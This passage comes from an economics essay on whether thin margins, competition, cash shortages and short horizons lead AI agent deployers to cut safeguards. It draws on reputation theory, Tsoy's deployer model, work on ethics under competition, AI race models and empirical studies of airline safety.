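A deployer that handles a million tasks a month at 50 cents each earns $50,000 a month in premium, which is worth $5 million at a discount rate of 1% a month. Rivals will spend up to about $5 million on things such as advertising and free trials to reach the same position. A company that spends the full $5 million makes no profit overall. But it can't recover the money, and exposure would still cost it $5 million in future premiums.

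Shapiro reaches the same result by a different argument. New sellers have no reputation, so at first they must sell a good product at the price of a bad one. In the example, they supply 45-cent service for 35 cents until customers recognise that it is careful. If the monthly chance of recognition is 2%, the same as the chance of exposure, the later premium of 5 cents exactly repays the expected loss. In the published version of his theory, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), the premium both deters sellers from cutting quality and compensates them for having built a reputation.

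A low net margin is therefore weak evidence of how much incentive a company has to be careful. At 90 cents a ticket, the refund agent has a net margin of zero but a premium of 30 cents. Gross margin is somewhat more informative, because a company with hardly any gross margin cannot have much of a premium. Cursor had a negative gross margin in early 2026, so it had no current premium to lose. Its reputation was worth protecting only because its prices might later rise or its costs fall, or because a buyer might expect them to.

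Spending protects quality in this way only if the company cannot get the money back and loses the benefit when customers leave. Buying specialised machinery with little resale value meets these conditions, but advertising that the company must repeat every month to keep its customers does not, because it is a running cost. A deployer has less of this kind of spending to lose than a manufacturer, because it rents models and computing power by the call and can stop paying for them almost at once.

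Large software companies have an advantage because a scandal over one product may reduce sales of their other products under the same brand. Klein and Leffler argue that such a company can sustain quality with a smaller premium on each product, as long as customers react to a scandal by buying less across the whole range. It is unclear whether a retailer would give up its office software because the same company's refund agent had misbehaved.

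### When a company lacks the cash

A shortage of cash stops a company from paying for a safeguard it wants, whereas reputation matters when a company could pay but is tempted not to. A cash shortage makes agents less safe only if the safeguard costs money before it brings any benefit, the company runs out of its own cash, outside money costs more than the company's own, and the company would spend an extra dollar of profit on the safeguard.

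Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, explain why raising money from outside costs a company more than using its own cash. Managers know more about their projects than investors do. Investors who can't tell good companies from bad ones charge the good ones extra to cover the losses they expect on the rest, and banks may refuse to lend at all. Suppose a testing programme costs a deployer $100,000 now and will save it $115,000 in mistaken refunds a year from now, a return of 15%. The programme is worth funding with the deployer's own cash if that cash would otherwise earn 5%, but not with money raised at 25%.

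Fazzari and colleagues tested whether available cash affects investment, using data on 422 growing American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984. They reasoned that companies paying almost no dividends had probably used up their own money, while those paying large dividends had cash to spare. After adjusting for companies' prospects as reflected in their stock prices, they found that the 49 companies with the lowest dividends invested about 46 cents more in plant and equipment for each extra dollar of cash flow, compared with 23 cents for the 334 with the highest. The gap was widest in the early 1970s, at 67 cents compared with 25, when investors still knew little about most of the low-dividend companies.

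Economists dispute what these figures mean. A company whose products are selling well has both more cash and better reasons to invest, and share prices are a poor measure of those reasons. Kaplan and Zingales argued in 1997 that the link between investment and cash flow is not a good sign that a company is short of cash. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied in *Investment-cash flow sensitivities are useful* that the two had misjudged which companies were short of money. Kaplan and Zingales rejected that reply in *Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities are not Valid Measures of Financing Constraints*.

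The link between cash flow and investment has weakened over time. Liao, Nolte and Pawlina (2023), in *Can Capital Adjustment Costs Explain the Decline in Investment–Cash Flow Sensitivity?*, studied American manufacturers from 1977 to 2019. An extra dollar of cash flow went with 27 cents of extra investment at the start, but the effect was no longer statistically significant from 2002–2006 onwards. They also cite earlier work that found the same decline for research and development, which resembles software testing more than buying machines does. They think the link weakened because installing new technology and retraining staff came to absorb more of each dollar, not because companies found money easier to raise. *The evolution of financial constraints* finds instead that access to outside funds did improve, although cash flow still helps companies that lack such access and tighter credit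 hurts smaller companies most.

Many AI companies run on investors' money, which further complicates the theory because their margins are a poor guide to what they can afford. But that money may come with pressure to spend it on growth, which investors can see far more easily than the quality of a start-up's tests. A cash shortage is a more plausible threat at small deployers without such backing, and for safeguards with high upfront costs, such as a test suite or a specially trained checking model.

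A rich company doesn't necessarily spend its money on safety, either. The high-dividend manufacturers in the 1988 study paid 42% of their income to shareholders and invested the equivalent of about 57% of their cash flow, compared with about 87% at the low-dividend companies. If a company has already bought every safeguard it considers worthwhile, it will use the extra profit from a higher margin for something else.

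### When the end is near

The reputation condition assumes that the deployer expects to stay in business. Klein and Leffler point out that no premium, however large, protects buyers if everyone knows when a seller will close. The seller will cheat in its last month. Buyers who know this will refuse to pay for quality in that month, so the seller has nothing to protect in the month before and cheats then too, and so on back to the present. This doesn't happen if the closing date is uncertain, but the seller still has less incentive to maintain quality when it is likely to close.

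If the deployer in the example has a 2% chance of failing each month, or about one in five over a year, the premium it needs rises from 5 cents to about 15. Maksimovic and Titman (1991) developed this idea for companies in debt in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*. Phillips and Sertsios (2011) explain it in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*: a higher chance of default works like a higher discount rate. If the company defaults, its creditors bear the loss of future customers, so the shareholders have less reason to prevent that loss.

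Skipping safeguards can also delay a deployer's failure. Suppose a deployer has $600,000 left and loses $200,000 a month, so its money will last three months. It handles a million tasks a month, so dropping a 10-cent check on each task would save $100,000 a month and make the money last six months. If it hopes to raise money or land a big customer in month five, the check seems expendable. Phillips and Sertsios describe such a quality cut as an involuntary loan from customers. The company hopes that demand will recover before customers notice, and that it can rebuild its reputation afterwards.

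A thin margin does not by itself keep a company from planning ahead. A company with a small, steady profit and no debt can look many years ahead, while one with a high gross margin and large repayments due may not. Maksimovic and Titman find that debt can even make a promise of quality more believable if the company's assets would sell for a good price in liquidation. Few deployers have such assets, since they rent most of what they use. Limited assets also cap the damages that a failing company can pay.

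Formal bankruptcy may restore some of the incentive. Under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, a company can suspend payments to most creditors while it reorganises. Its managers have to convince a judge that the business can survive, so they need customers. Phillips and Sertsios therefore expected quality to recover after a bankruptcy filing, and tested this on airlines.

A healthy deployer can also have a short horizon if it expects its premium to disappear. Suppose the deployer in the example believes that commodity competition will wipe out its premium in a year. Exposure would then cost it only twelve months of premiums instead of an endless stream, so it would need a premium of about 44 cents today, almost nine times as much as before. A deployer that expects agents to become a commodity can therefore take less care while prices are still high.

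### Which safeguards depend on the margin

Some safeguards pay for themselves at any margin. Rose notes that an airline with fewer accidents may have lower insurance and wage costs, and may be able to charge higher fares. A deployer has similar reasons to avoid mistakes it has to pay for. If a 10-cent check prevents one wrong refund in every 500 tickets, and each wrong refund would cost the deployer $60 under its contract, the check saves 12 cents a ticket. Even a deployer with no premium should keep the check, provided it can find the cash and expects to stay in business long enough to benefit from the savings. If the contract made the deployer pay only half of each loss, the check would save 6 cents a ticket and have a net cost of 4 cents. With the earlier discount rate and chance of exposure, the deployer would then need a premium of 2 cents to keep the check.

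For everything else, the premium needed depends on the cost of the safeguard divided by the chance that customers notice when it is missing, so a cheaper safeguard can need a higher premium. For example, a fraud check that costs 4 cents a task needs a premium of only 0.4 cents if its absence has a 10% chance each month of showing up in a retailer's accounts. A filter that stops a hijacked agent from emailing fraudulent links to strangers costs 2 cents a task but needs a premium of 20 cents, because the victims don't know which company supplied the agent, and the chance that the retailer hears of it and blames the deployer is only 0.1% a month. If competition cuts the deployer's premium from 40 cents to 15, the deployer still has good reason to keep the fraud check but now gains by dropping the filter.

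## How competition between deployers changes safety spending

Competition may lead a deployer to drop the filter that protects strangers but spend more on its fraud check, because it pays for wrong refunds just as it pays for hosting and model calls. Suppose two deployers each pay retailers 12 cents a ticket in compensation for wrong refunds. One finds a check that halves this and costs 2 cents a ticket. It saves 4 cents a ticket, so it can charge 3 cents less than its rival and still earn a cent more. It wins more tickets when retailers can switch more easily.

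In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe three conditions for the market to encourage safety. Companies must know how safe their products are, customers must be able to find out, and companies must lose sales, lose reputation or pay damages when their products are unsafe. They doubted that buyers of AI would have enough information, since even experts struggle to explain why a neural network made a particular decision.

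### One provider and many deployers

Tsoy models a market with one model provider and m competing deployers. An earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari has only one deployer, so it cannot show the effects of competition between deployers. In Tsoy's model, the provider first decides how much to spend on model safety. Each deployer then bargains with the provider over the access fee. Next, each deployer decides how much safety training to add, for instance with its own private data. Finally, the deployers decide how much to sell, and the price settles at the level where customers buy all of it.

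Safety spending in this model means paying for training examples. More examples make accidents rarer, with diminishing returns, and each accident costs the deployer money through fines or lost reputation. Tsoy solves the model from the last step backwards, because each company looks ahead to what the others will do. A deployer's own spending comes out as

k = max(0, K − n^ρ), where K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

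Here k is the number of examples the deployer adds, K is the safety level it wants, and n^ρ is the part of that level the provider has already supplied. The number of examples from the provider is n, which starts at 1 to represent a model without extra safety training. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well those examples carry over to the deployer's work. Each example the deployer adds costs λ. Accidents that training could prevent cost the deployer b per sale at a safety level of 1 and b/K^β at a level of K, so accidents fall faster with training when β is higher.

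That leaves A, the profit a deployer gains for each dollar it takes off its cost per sale:

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))), where q = (1 − a − w)/(2 + γ(m − 1))

Competition affects K only through A. M is the number of customers, q is the amount each deployer sells to each customer, and γ measures, from 0 to 1, how interchangeable customers find the products. In the formula for q, the 1 is the highest price anyone would pay, a is the deployer's cost per sale with a perfectly trained model, and w is the provider's cost of running the model per sale.

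If the deployers' products are close substitutes (γ = 0.9), β is 1, and the provider spends nothing, each deployer's safety level is K, the square root of bA/λ. A is 0.432 × M(1 − a − w) with two deployers and 0.164 × M(1 − a − w) with ten. The square root of 0.164/0.432 is 0.62, so each deployer's safety level is 38% lower with ten deployers than with two.

Tsoy compares this level with the one that would maximise the industry's joint profit, including the provider's, and the one that would maximise "market welfare", which also counts what customers gain from their purchases. Both have the same formula as K, but with a different A. In the table, 100 is the level that each of two deployers chooses.

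| | 2 deployers | 10 deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety level each deployer chooses | 100 | 62 |
| Level that maximises joint profit | 74 | 21 |
| Level that maximises market welfare | 104 | 50 |

A deployer in a market of ten is less safe than one in a market of two, but its safety level is still 2.9 times the level that would maximise the ten deployers' joint profit. It is less safe because it sells 71% less, while training costs the same however many sales it protects. Its margin on each sale is also 71% lower, so it has less to gain from winning more sales.

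The second result arises because a deployer that lowers its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. With two deployers, 45 cents of every extra dollar it earns this way comes out of its rival's profit. With ten deployers, 88 cents comes out of its rivals' profits. A deployer deciding alone counts the whole dollar as a gain, while a cartel would count only 55 cents with two deployers and 12 cents with ten. As the number of deployers grows, the cartel's preferred level of safety spending therefore falls much faster than the level a deployer would choose alone.

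Tsoy concludes that competition generally leads deployers to invest more in safety. Competing deployers do invest more than the cartel, but less than they would in a market with fewer sellers. With ten deployers instead of two, safety is lower and preventable accidents cost 62% more per sale. Customers also buy 44% more in total, so the total cost of preventable accidents more than doubles.

Competition can also increase because products become more alike, which is closer to what commoditisation means. Going from unrelated products (γ = 0) to close substitutes (γ = 0.9) lowers each deployer's safety level by 43% when there are ten deployers, but by only 7% when there are two. With two deployers, the safety level is lowest at γ = 0.67 and then rises slightly, because it is easier to take customers from a single rival when the products are nearly identical.

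### The provider's share of the work

One provider can make the model safer for every deployer at once, so it would often be cheaper for the provider to do much of the safety training. It may still do too little, because it pays the full cost and gets back only a share of what the training saves deployers. It spends the money before it negotiates fees, and each deployer then bargains separately over the value of access.

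Suppose ten deployers each want a safety level of 6.2. Examples cost the same for everyone, ρ is 0.5, and the provider gets half of the gains from each bargain through a flat subscription. The industry would spend the least if the provider raised n to 25, which supplies a level of 5 and leaves each deployer to add 1.2. Instead, the provider stops at n = 6.25, which supplies 2.5 and leaves each deployer to add 3.7. The industry then pays for about 42 examples instead of 36. If the provider charges by the token, it stops at n = 2.3, because a fee that rises with sales makes the deployer less competitive, so the deployer agrees to pay less.

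In this example, the provider's underspending wastes money without making any agent less safe, because the deployers want a level of 6.2 and make up whatever is missing. Extra spending by the provider would only replace the deployers' spending, and would not make agents safer, until the provider supplied more than 6.2 by itself.

This changes when there are many deployers, because each one wants less safety and the provider has more customers to recover its costs from. In the subscription example, which uses invented figures, the safety level falls from 10 with two deployers to 4.7 with 19, at which point the provider supplies all of it. Adding more deployers then raises the level very slightly, but never above 4.9. In this example, the provider keeps safety from falling below about half the level that two deployers would choose.

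The floor depends on a provider that earns money from safety training. Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower their fees without changing safety levels, as long as deployers find it hard to switch. If switching were free, providers would compete away their profits and leave the market until one remained. Deployers that use an open-weight model have no provider to do extra training for them. In the example, 100 such deployers would reach a safety level of only 2.1.

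### How far the model reaches

These results depend on b, the accident cost that the deployer bears. With β at 1, the safety level varies with the square root of b, so if customers and regulators notice only a quarter of accidents, the deployer's preferred level halves. Going from two deployers to ten has the same effect as hiding 62% of accidents. Which company in the chain pays matters less. If a regulator moved part of the existing cost from deployers to the provider, the provider would recover it through higher fees and nobody's safety spending would change.

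In the table, ten deployers appear to overspend, since 62 is above the welfare-maximising level of 50. But market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy adds in an appendix. Suppose training could prevent all the accidents concerned, and each one costs the deployer $100. Under his formula, ten deployers spend too little if the uncompensated harm to consumers exceeds about $56 per accident. If that harm is as large as the deployer's own cost, deployers spend too little regardless of how many there are or how similar their products are. Harm to strangers would count in the same way.

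Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that decline steadily as training data grows. It also has no safeguard that slows the agent down or limits its features, so we can learn little from it about human approval or restricted access. Its deployers never run out of cash, and none of them can hide a cut in quality to exploit customers' trust. They also compete by choosing how much to sell, which keeps margins positive even when products are almost identical. Real deployers can expand quickly, so a price war could leave thinner margins than the model predicts.

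### When misconduct spreads

Competition can push down standards for safeguards that save the deployer nothing, even if every owner would prefer to behave well. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumes that owners value ethical conduct and spend more on it when they are richer. If one company cuts costs through misconduct, it can lower its price. Its rivals have to match that price, so their incomes fall and they become less willing to pay for good conduct. Those that refuse to copy the misconduct may go out of business.

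A filter that stops a hijacked agent from emailing strangers might cost the agent's owner 2 cents a task. An owner who would earn 20 cents a task without the filter gives up a tenth of that income to keep it, but would give up half if a price war cut the 20 cents to 4.

Shleifer applies the argument to child labour, corruption, executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial activities of universities. Corruption is the closest parallel to agents. A bribe that reduces a company's taxes benefits both the company and the official, so neither reports it and the practice spreads. A bribe for a permit the company was already entitled to raises its costs and gives it a reason to complain. A missing filter resembles the tax bribe, because the deployer saves money and the retailer pays a lower price, while the people who receive the fraudulent links had no part in the deal.

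Shleifer argues that moral pressure works better on companies with profits to spare, such as Nike, whose brand earns it extra profit. He doubts that customers will punish bad conduct soon enough to save the companies that behaved well. He is more hopeful about the very long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical behaviour. His essay relies on examples and has no formal model or new data.

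Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, questions whether richer people really are more ethical and gets a different result from a formal model. Companies set prices, customers choose between them, and each owner then secretly decides how much to gain from misconduct on each sale. More misconduct brings in more money, but it also troubles the owner's conscience and increases the chance of a penalty. The owner's best choice works out as

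y = (1 − ωα)/(2φδ) − g/2

where y is the gain from misconduct per sale and g is the honest margin per sale. Each dollar gained costs customers α dollars, and ω is the weight the owner gives to their loss. The chance of getting caught is φ × y, and a company that is caught loses a share δ of its profit. If the formula gives a negative number, the owner behaves honestly.

In the refund example, the direct cost is 40 cents a ticket, so the margin is 60 cents at a price of $1.00 and 40 cents at 80 cents. Suppose each dollar gained from misconduct costs customers $2, the owner gives their loss a weight of 0.2, gaining 10 cents a ticket this way carries a 10% chance of getting caught, and the penalty is all of the profit. At $1.00, the owner does best by avoiding misconduct. At 80 cents, the owner does best by gaining 10 cents a ticket from it, because the thinner margin leaves less profit for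 the penalty to take away. The deployer would save that same 10 cents by dropping its checks and approvals.

The number of tickets doesn't appear in this formula. If a new rival takes half of a company's sales but doesn't change its margin, the gain, the guilt and the penalty all halve, and the owner has no reason to act differently. In Tsoy's model, the same loss of sales would reduce safety training.

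New rivals do not always reduce margins. Hundreds of American banks issue credit cards, yet interest rates have stayed well above the cost of funds. In what Thanassoulis calls a niche market, a company that loses customers to a newcomer raises its price, because enough of its remaining customers value its product highly, and misconduct falls. In a mass market, where many customers see little difference between products, companies respond to competition by cutting prices, and misconduct rises. The market for refund agents looks like a mass market when the customers are small shops on a standard platform, but it may be closer to a niche when the customer is a large retailer with unusual payment systems. Thanassoulis and Shleifer both expect competition to increase misconduct in commodity markets, though for different reasons.

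Thanassoulis finds two exceptions even in mass markets. The first arises when all customers understand the companies' incentives, and so distrust low prices, and lose at least twice what a company gains from misconduct. No company then commits it. This protects the retailer, as the customer, but not strangers, whose losses don't affect its choice of supplier. The second exception is misconduct that provokes instinctive disgust. The owner feels this disgust in full however small the gain, so in a crowded market, where each company's gain is small, no company commits such misconduct. Thanassoulis guesses that money laundering belongs in this group and misselling does not. Trimming a test suite seems closer to misselling, because the harm is only a risk and the manager never sees a victim.

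Well-known scandals have occurred in markets with many companies and in markets with few. More than 6,600 firms were active in the British market for payment protection insurance, where misselling cost the industry tens of billions of pounds. Between 7 and 18 banks set LIBOR, the interest-rate benchmark that some of them manipulated. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, are more optimistic than Shleifer. In their model, intense competition does not make suppliers who care about consequences less ethical, even though each could argue that someone else would do the same harm. But it may lower the standards of non-profits and highly ethical suppliers. The same could happen to a deployer that pays for safeguards its rivals consider unnecessary.

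### Competing on price and racing to be first

Much of the research on competition and AI safety is about speed. Askell and colleagues were mainly concerned with companies that skip precautions to release a system first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that companies that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious rivals. This pressure differs from that of a price war because it comes from the time safeguards take rather than the money they cost, so even a company with excellent margins can feel it.

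Models of races often leave out the prices customers pay. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of the companies' total performance. The winner takes the whole prize, while a disaster hurts every company. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed.

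Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, leave out price competition to isolate the effect of timing. Two companies can each launch now, or test for one period and launch later. An example with invented figures shows how they can launch too soon. A safe agent earns $1 million per period for a company that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it $9.5 million. Each company's agent has a 10% chance of being unsafe, independently of the other's, and one more period of testing would reveal whether it is. A company that launches alone now therefore loses $50,000 on average in the first period (0.9 × $1 million − 0.1 × $9.5 million).

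But suppose the first company to launch keeps 60% of the later market instead of half. The extra share is worth $100,000 if both agents turn out to be safe. The chance of that is 81%, so the extra share is worth $81,000 on average. That is more than the $50,000, so each company launches early. Since both do, neither gets the extra share, and each is $25,000 worse off than if both had waited.

Choi and colleagues, like Tsoy, judge outcomes by joint profit. They find that competition can make companies too careless, whereas Tsoy finds that it makes deployers spend too much on safety. In both models, a company ignores what its rivals lose when it takes their customers. Deployers in Tsoy's model win customers by reducing accident costs, while companies in Choi and colleagues' model win them by launching early.

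Competition doesn't always make companies rush. Choi and colleagues find that companies may wait too long if they can learn from a rival's launch, and Askell and colleagues note that latecomers often do better than pioneers. The largest effects in this literature also don't apply directly to deployers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his illustrative scenario, they take 18 months when racing and 69 under a common rule, but their income from customers plays no part in the result.

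Experimental evidence on races is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by one step. An unsafe move advanced them by one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but increased the risk of a setback if they won or tied. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe move. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so. Being behind also seemed to encourage it, though the evidence for that is weaker.

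Deployers can face both kinds of competition, and switching costs affect them in opposite ways. Switching costs give the first supplier an advantage, as Choi and colleagues point out, and then protect its margin. A company selling refund agents to large retailers may therefore rush its tests to win a three-year contract, then have money to spare for safeguards. A company selling a simple tool that shops can replace in an afternoon has less reason to hurry but will find it harder to charge for safeguards.

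## Profits and safety in airlines, trucking and manufacturing

Airlines offer the best test of whether thinner profits make companies less safe. American airlines have to disclose their finances even when privately owned, and the National Transportation Safety Board records their accidents, so researchers can compare profits with accidents over decades. There is also good evidence from factories and other workplaces, but very little from trucking.

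Some of the studies measure low margins, some increased competition, and some financial distress, meaning heavy debt or a shortage of cash. These pressures often occur together, but not always, so evidence about distressed companies is a poor guide to what a solvent deployer would do after a price war.

### Margins and accidents at 35 airlines

Rose tested the link between profit and safety using data from 1957 to 1986 on 35 large American passenger airlines. She compared the number of accidents an airline had each year with its operating margin the year before. The operating margin is the share of revenue left after all operating costs, including wear on the aircraft, but before interest and tax. An accident is an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. Rose used the earlier year's margin because an accident itself reduces profit through repairs,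 compensation and lost bookings, so a comparison within the same year could make low profits look like the cause of accidents when they were the result.

Her model was

expected accidents = departures × exp(b × margin + other factors)

The other factors include the average length of an airline's flights, its experience, its share of international flights and whether it flew in Alaska, where accidents were about three and a half times as common. A separate term for each year accounts for anything that affected all airlines at once, such as better air traffic control.

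The estimate of b was −0.97, so each extra percentage point of margin was associated with about 1% fewer accidents the next year. A margin 7.6 points higher, one standard deviation in the data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This last estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 15% fewer accidents to slightly more accidents.

Fatal accidents may depend more on profit than accidents overall do. In *Fear of Flying?*, a later review of the research, Rose (1991) calculated that a profit margin 5 percentage points higher went with about 5% fewer accidents overall but over 15% fewer fatal ones. The figure for fatal accidents is less precise because each airline in the sample averaged only about one every six years.

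Less profitable airlines could have more accidents even if low profits did no harm, because bad managers may both earn less and run less safe airlines. So Rose also compared each airline only with itself, to see whether it had more accidents than usual after years when its margin was lower than usual. This comparison removes the effect of anything that stayed the same throughout the period, such as consistently bad management or dangerous routes. The link between low margins and accidents became stronger, and the estimate became more precise.

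This comparison can't remove the effects of changes within an airline over time. For example, an airline that expands quickly may lose money on its new routes and also hire inexperienced pilots. Its profits would fall and its accidents would rise, though neither caused the other. The one-year delay doesn't rule out this problem, because trouble that lasts for several years could lower profits in one year and cause accidents in the next. Rose found only a weak tendency for unexplained accidents to persist from year to year, so long-lasting trouble probably explains little of the result.

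The average combines different results for small and large airlines. To study this difference, Rose also counted incidents, which are hazards that did not end in an accident. Incidents are nearly 30 times as common as accidents, so Rose could make fairly precise estimates from just six years of data on 26 airlines, from 1981 to 1986.

| Average departures a year | Airlines in the accident data | Accidents, per extra point of margin | Reported incidents, per extra point of margin |
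|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | 2.0 to 2.8% fewer | 4 to 8% fewer |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | 0.4 to 1.8% fewer | 2 to 3% fewer |
| Over 225,000 | 6 | No clear effect | 0.7 to 1.4% more |

Accidents are too rare to prove that the three groups differ. The incident data show a clear difference, but incident counts depend partly on what airlines choose to report. International flights had almost no reported incidents, probably because many went unreported. If struggling airlines hide more of their incidents, the true effect at small airlines is larger than the table shows. At large airlines, the extra incidents after profitable years might reflect more thorough reporting.

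Rose offers several explanations for the difference. Large airlines may find it easier to borrow. Outsiders may know more about their safety, because a record of many flights is more informative. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the safety rules, may also watch them more closely. She cannot distinguish between these explanations with her data, and they lead to different predictions about AI companies.

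Other research broadly supports Rose's result. Evans studied about 100 airlines and found almost the same average effect. An earlier study by Golbe found no significant link at 11 airlines, but these were among the largest, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest airlines either.

All this evidence concerns low margins rather than financial distress. In the incident data, Rose also tested measures of debt and of cash available for immediate bills, but the results were inconsistent. For instance, small airlines with higher earnings relative to their interest payments reported more incidents.

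### Why accidents did not rise after deregulation

In 1978 the United States began to let airlines choose their own fares and routes, which directly tested the effect of more competition. The results seem at first to contradict the evidence on margins. According to Rose's review, accident rates after 1978 stayed close to the downward trend of 1955 to 1977. Accidents per million flights were 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before.

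The two findings are compatible because the effect of margins is small compared with the long-term improvement in safety. If competition took 5 percentage points off every airline's margin, there would be about 5% more accidents by Rose's estimate. The accident rate would then fall by 54% instead of 56%, a difference too small to notice in the trend. Her study of margins could detect such an effect because it compared airlines within the same year, when they all had access to much the same technology.

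Deregulation also left the FAA's safety rules in place. These set minimum standards for areas such as maintenance and training, which limits how far an airline can cut its spending, however thin its margin. In the same year as deregulation, the FAA tightened the rules for commuter aviation, which mostly uses small aircraft on short routes. It set stricter requirements for pilots, crew training and maintenance, and for the first time listed the minimum equipment for commuter flights. Passenger deaths per million boardings fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the improvement came in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the new rules addressed.

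Standards set by a larger partner may also have made some commuter airlines safer. Between 1970 and 1980, commuter airlines in the network of Allegheny, later USAir, matched the safety record of the jet airlines, while commuter airlines as a whole did much worse. Rose doubts that easier routes and better aircraft fully explain the difference. Concern for its own reputation may have given Allegheny a reason to demand more of its partners.

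Some of the airlines' savings did no visible harm. Kennet examined the maintenance histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the engines went longer between workshop visits but were no more likely to shut down. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, a larger drop than for accidents overall. Cutting safety spending therefore does not always reduce safety, since some of the old spending may have been wasted.

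The record of new airlines is less reassuring. Between 1979 and 1986, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 870,000 with 19 new airlines and 1 in 11.8 million with established ones. However, the figure for new airlines comes from three fatal accidents. New airlines did no worse on total accidents, and Evans found that they had about half as many as established airlines under similar conditions. He suggested that regulators were watching them more closely.

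Later data are also less favourable. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, found that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978. This does not directly contradict the 54% fall, because rates can rise from a much lower starting point. In Rose's figures, the rates for 1987 to 1990 were already slightly above the old trend, though four years are too few to tell a real change from chance.

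Fear of losing customers probably did not keep airlines safe by itself. Rose describes a study of 13 fatal accidents between 1978 and 1985. In the four months after an accident, airlines lost bookings worth about 10 to 15% of one month's traffic, though the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. In the simplest reputation model, the penalty is far harsher, because the airline permanently loses every customer.

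Passengers may have been right to react so little to crashes, because careful airlines have them too. They might react far more strongly to news that an airline had secretly skipped maintenance.

Regulators can strengthen the market's reaction. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979 and killed 273 people, shares in its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% in four days. They fell another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. After another DC-10 crash in 1989, the shares moved roughly in line with the market. Rose suspects investors in 1979 may have been reacting more to the FAA than to any damage to the company's reputation.

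### Profit targets and fuel prices

Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, an airline was most likely to have an accident when its profits were very close to its target. The risk was 7% lower for every 10% that profits were above or below the target. The study covered 915 accidents, and a second analysis, of 5,829 incidents, gave the same result.

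Madsen attributes this to people taking risks to reach a goal, often without realising it. An airline that is slightly short of its target can reach it with a small saving, such as putting off some maintenance. If it has already beaten the target or has no chance of reaching it, the same saving matters less.

This can conflict with Rose's result when an airline's margin falls far below its usual level. If an airline that usually earns 10% earns only 1% this year, Rose's estimates imply more accidents, while Madsen's pattern implies fewer. The two results need not conflict when margins are steady, because an airline that always earns 1% may be on target every year, as may one that always earns 10%. Madsen's study is therefore about pressure to reach a goal, not about low margins, distress or competition.

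Madsen argues that earlier studies disagreed because they looked for a straight-line relationship. A straight line fitted to a curve with a peak in the middle can slope up or down, depending on which side of the peak most airlines are on. That could explain some of the disagreement, but not why Rose found more accidents after an airline's own bad years. The two studies cover mostly different periods and very different numbers of airlines, so both patterns may be real.

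Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found something similar in American workplaces, according to the public health blog The Pump Handle. Injury rates were higher at companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that beat them comfortably or missed them. Pressure to meet forecasts can affect even very profitable companies. A deployer with a 60% gross margin may still postpone a $50,000 test to meet its quarterly profit forecast.

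Fuel prices are another way to test how lower profits affect safety, because airlines don't control them. *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) compared monthly fuel prices with 1,628 accidents and serious incidents at American airlines between 1990 and 2014. When fuel prices rose by 10% in a month, the number of accidents and incidents three months later was 8 to 9% higher. A typical month had five, so this is roughly one more every two months. Higher interest rates and a more volatile stock market were also associated with more accidents.

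The fuel effect is surprisingly large. Fuel makes up 20 to 30% of an airline's operating costs, so a 10% price rise cuts its margin by about 2 to 3 percentage points if it cannot raise fares. Rose's average estimate implies only 2 to 3% more accidents after a fall of that size. The statistical range around Stamolampros's figure runs from about 2% to 14%, so the two studies may agree only at the bottom of that range. The fuel result also disappears if the model uses a delay other than three months, which makes it less convincing.

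Stamolampros also examined whether the extra accidents came from managers' decisions or from stress among staff. When fuel prices rose, inspectors found more breaches of workplace safety rules at airlines, and more breaches were associated with more accidents. Employees' online reviews of their airlines were not significantly linked to accidents. Stamolampros concludes that managers' decisions are the more likely cause. But the reviews cover only 80 months, and the breaches concern rules that protect staff at work, so neither measure shows directly whether airlines cut spending on maintenance or training.

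Fuel prices mainly measure a squeeze on margins across the whole industry. The study also measures competition, using the biggest airlines' share of the market. Accidents were somewhat less common when the market became more concentrated, but the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so it is weak evidence that competition makes airlines less safe.

### Debt, product recalls and workplace injuries

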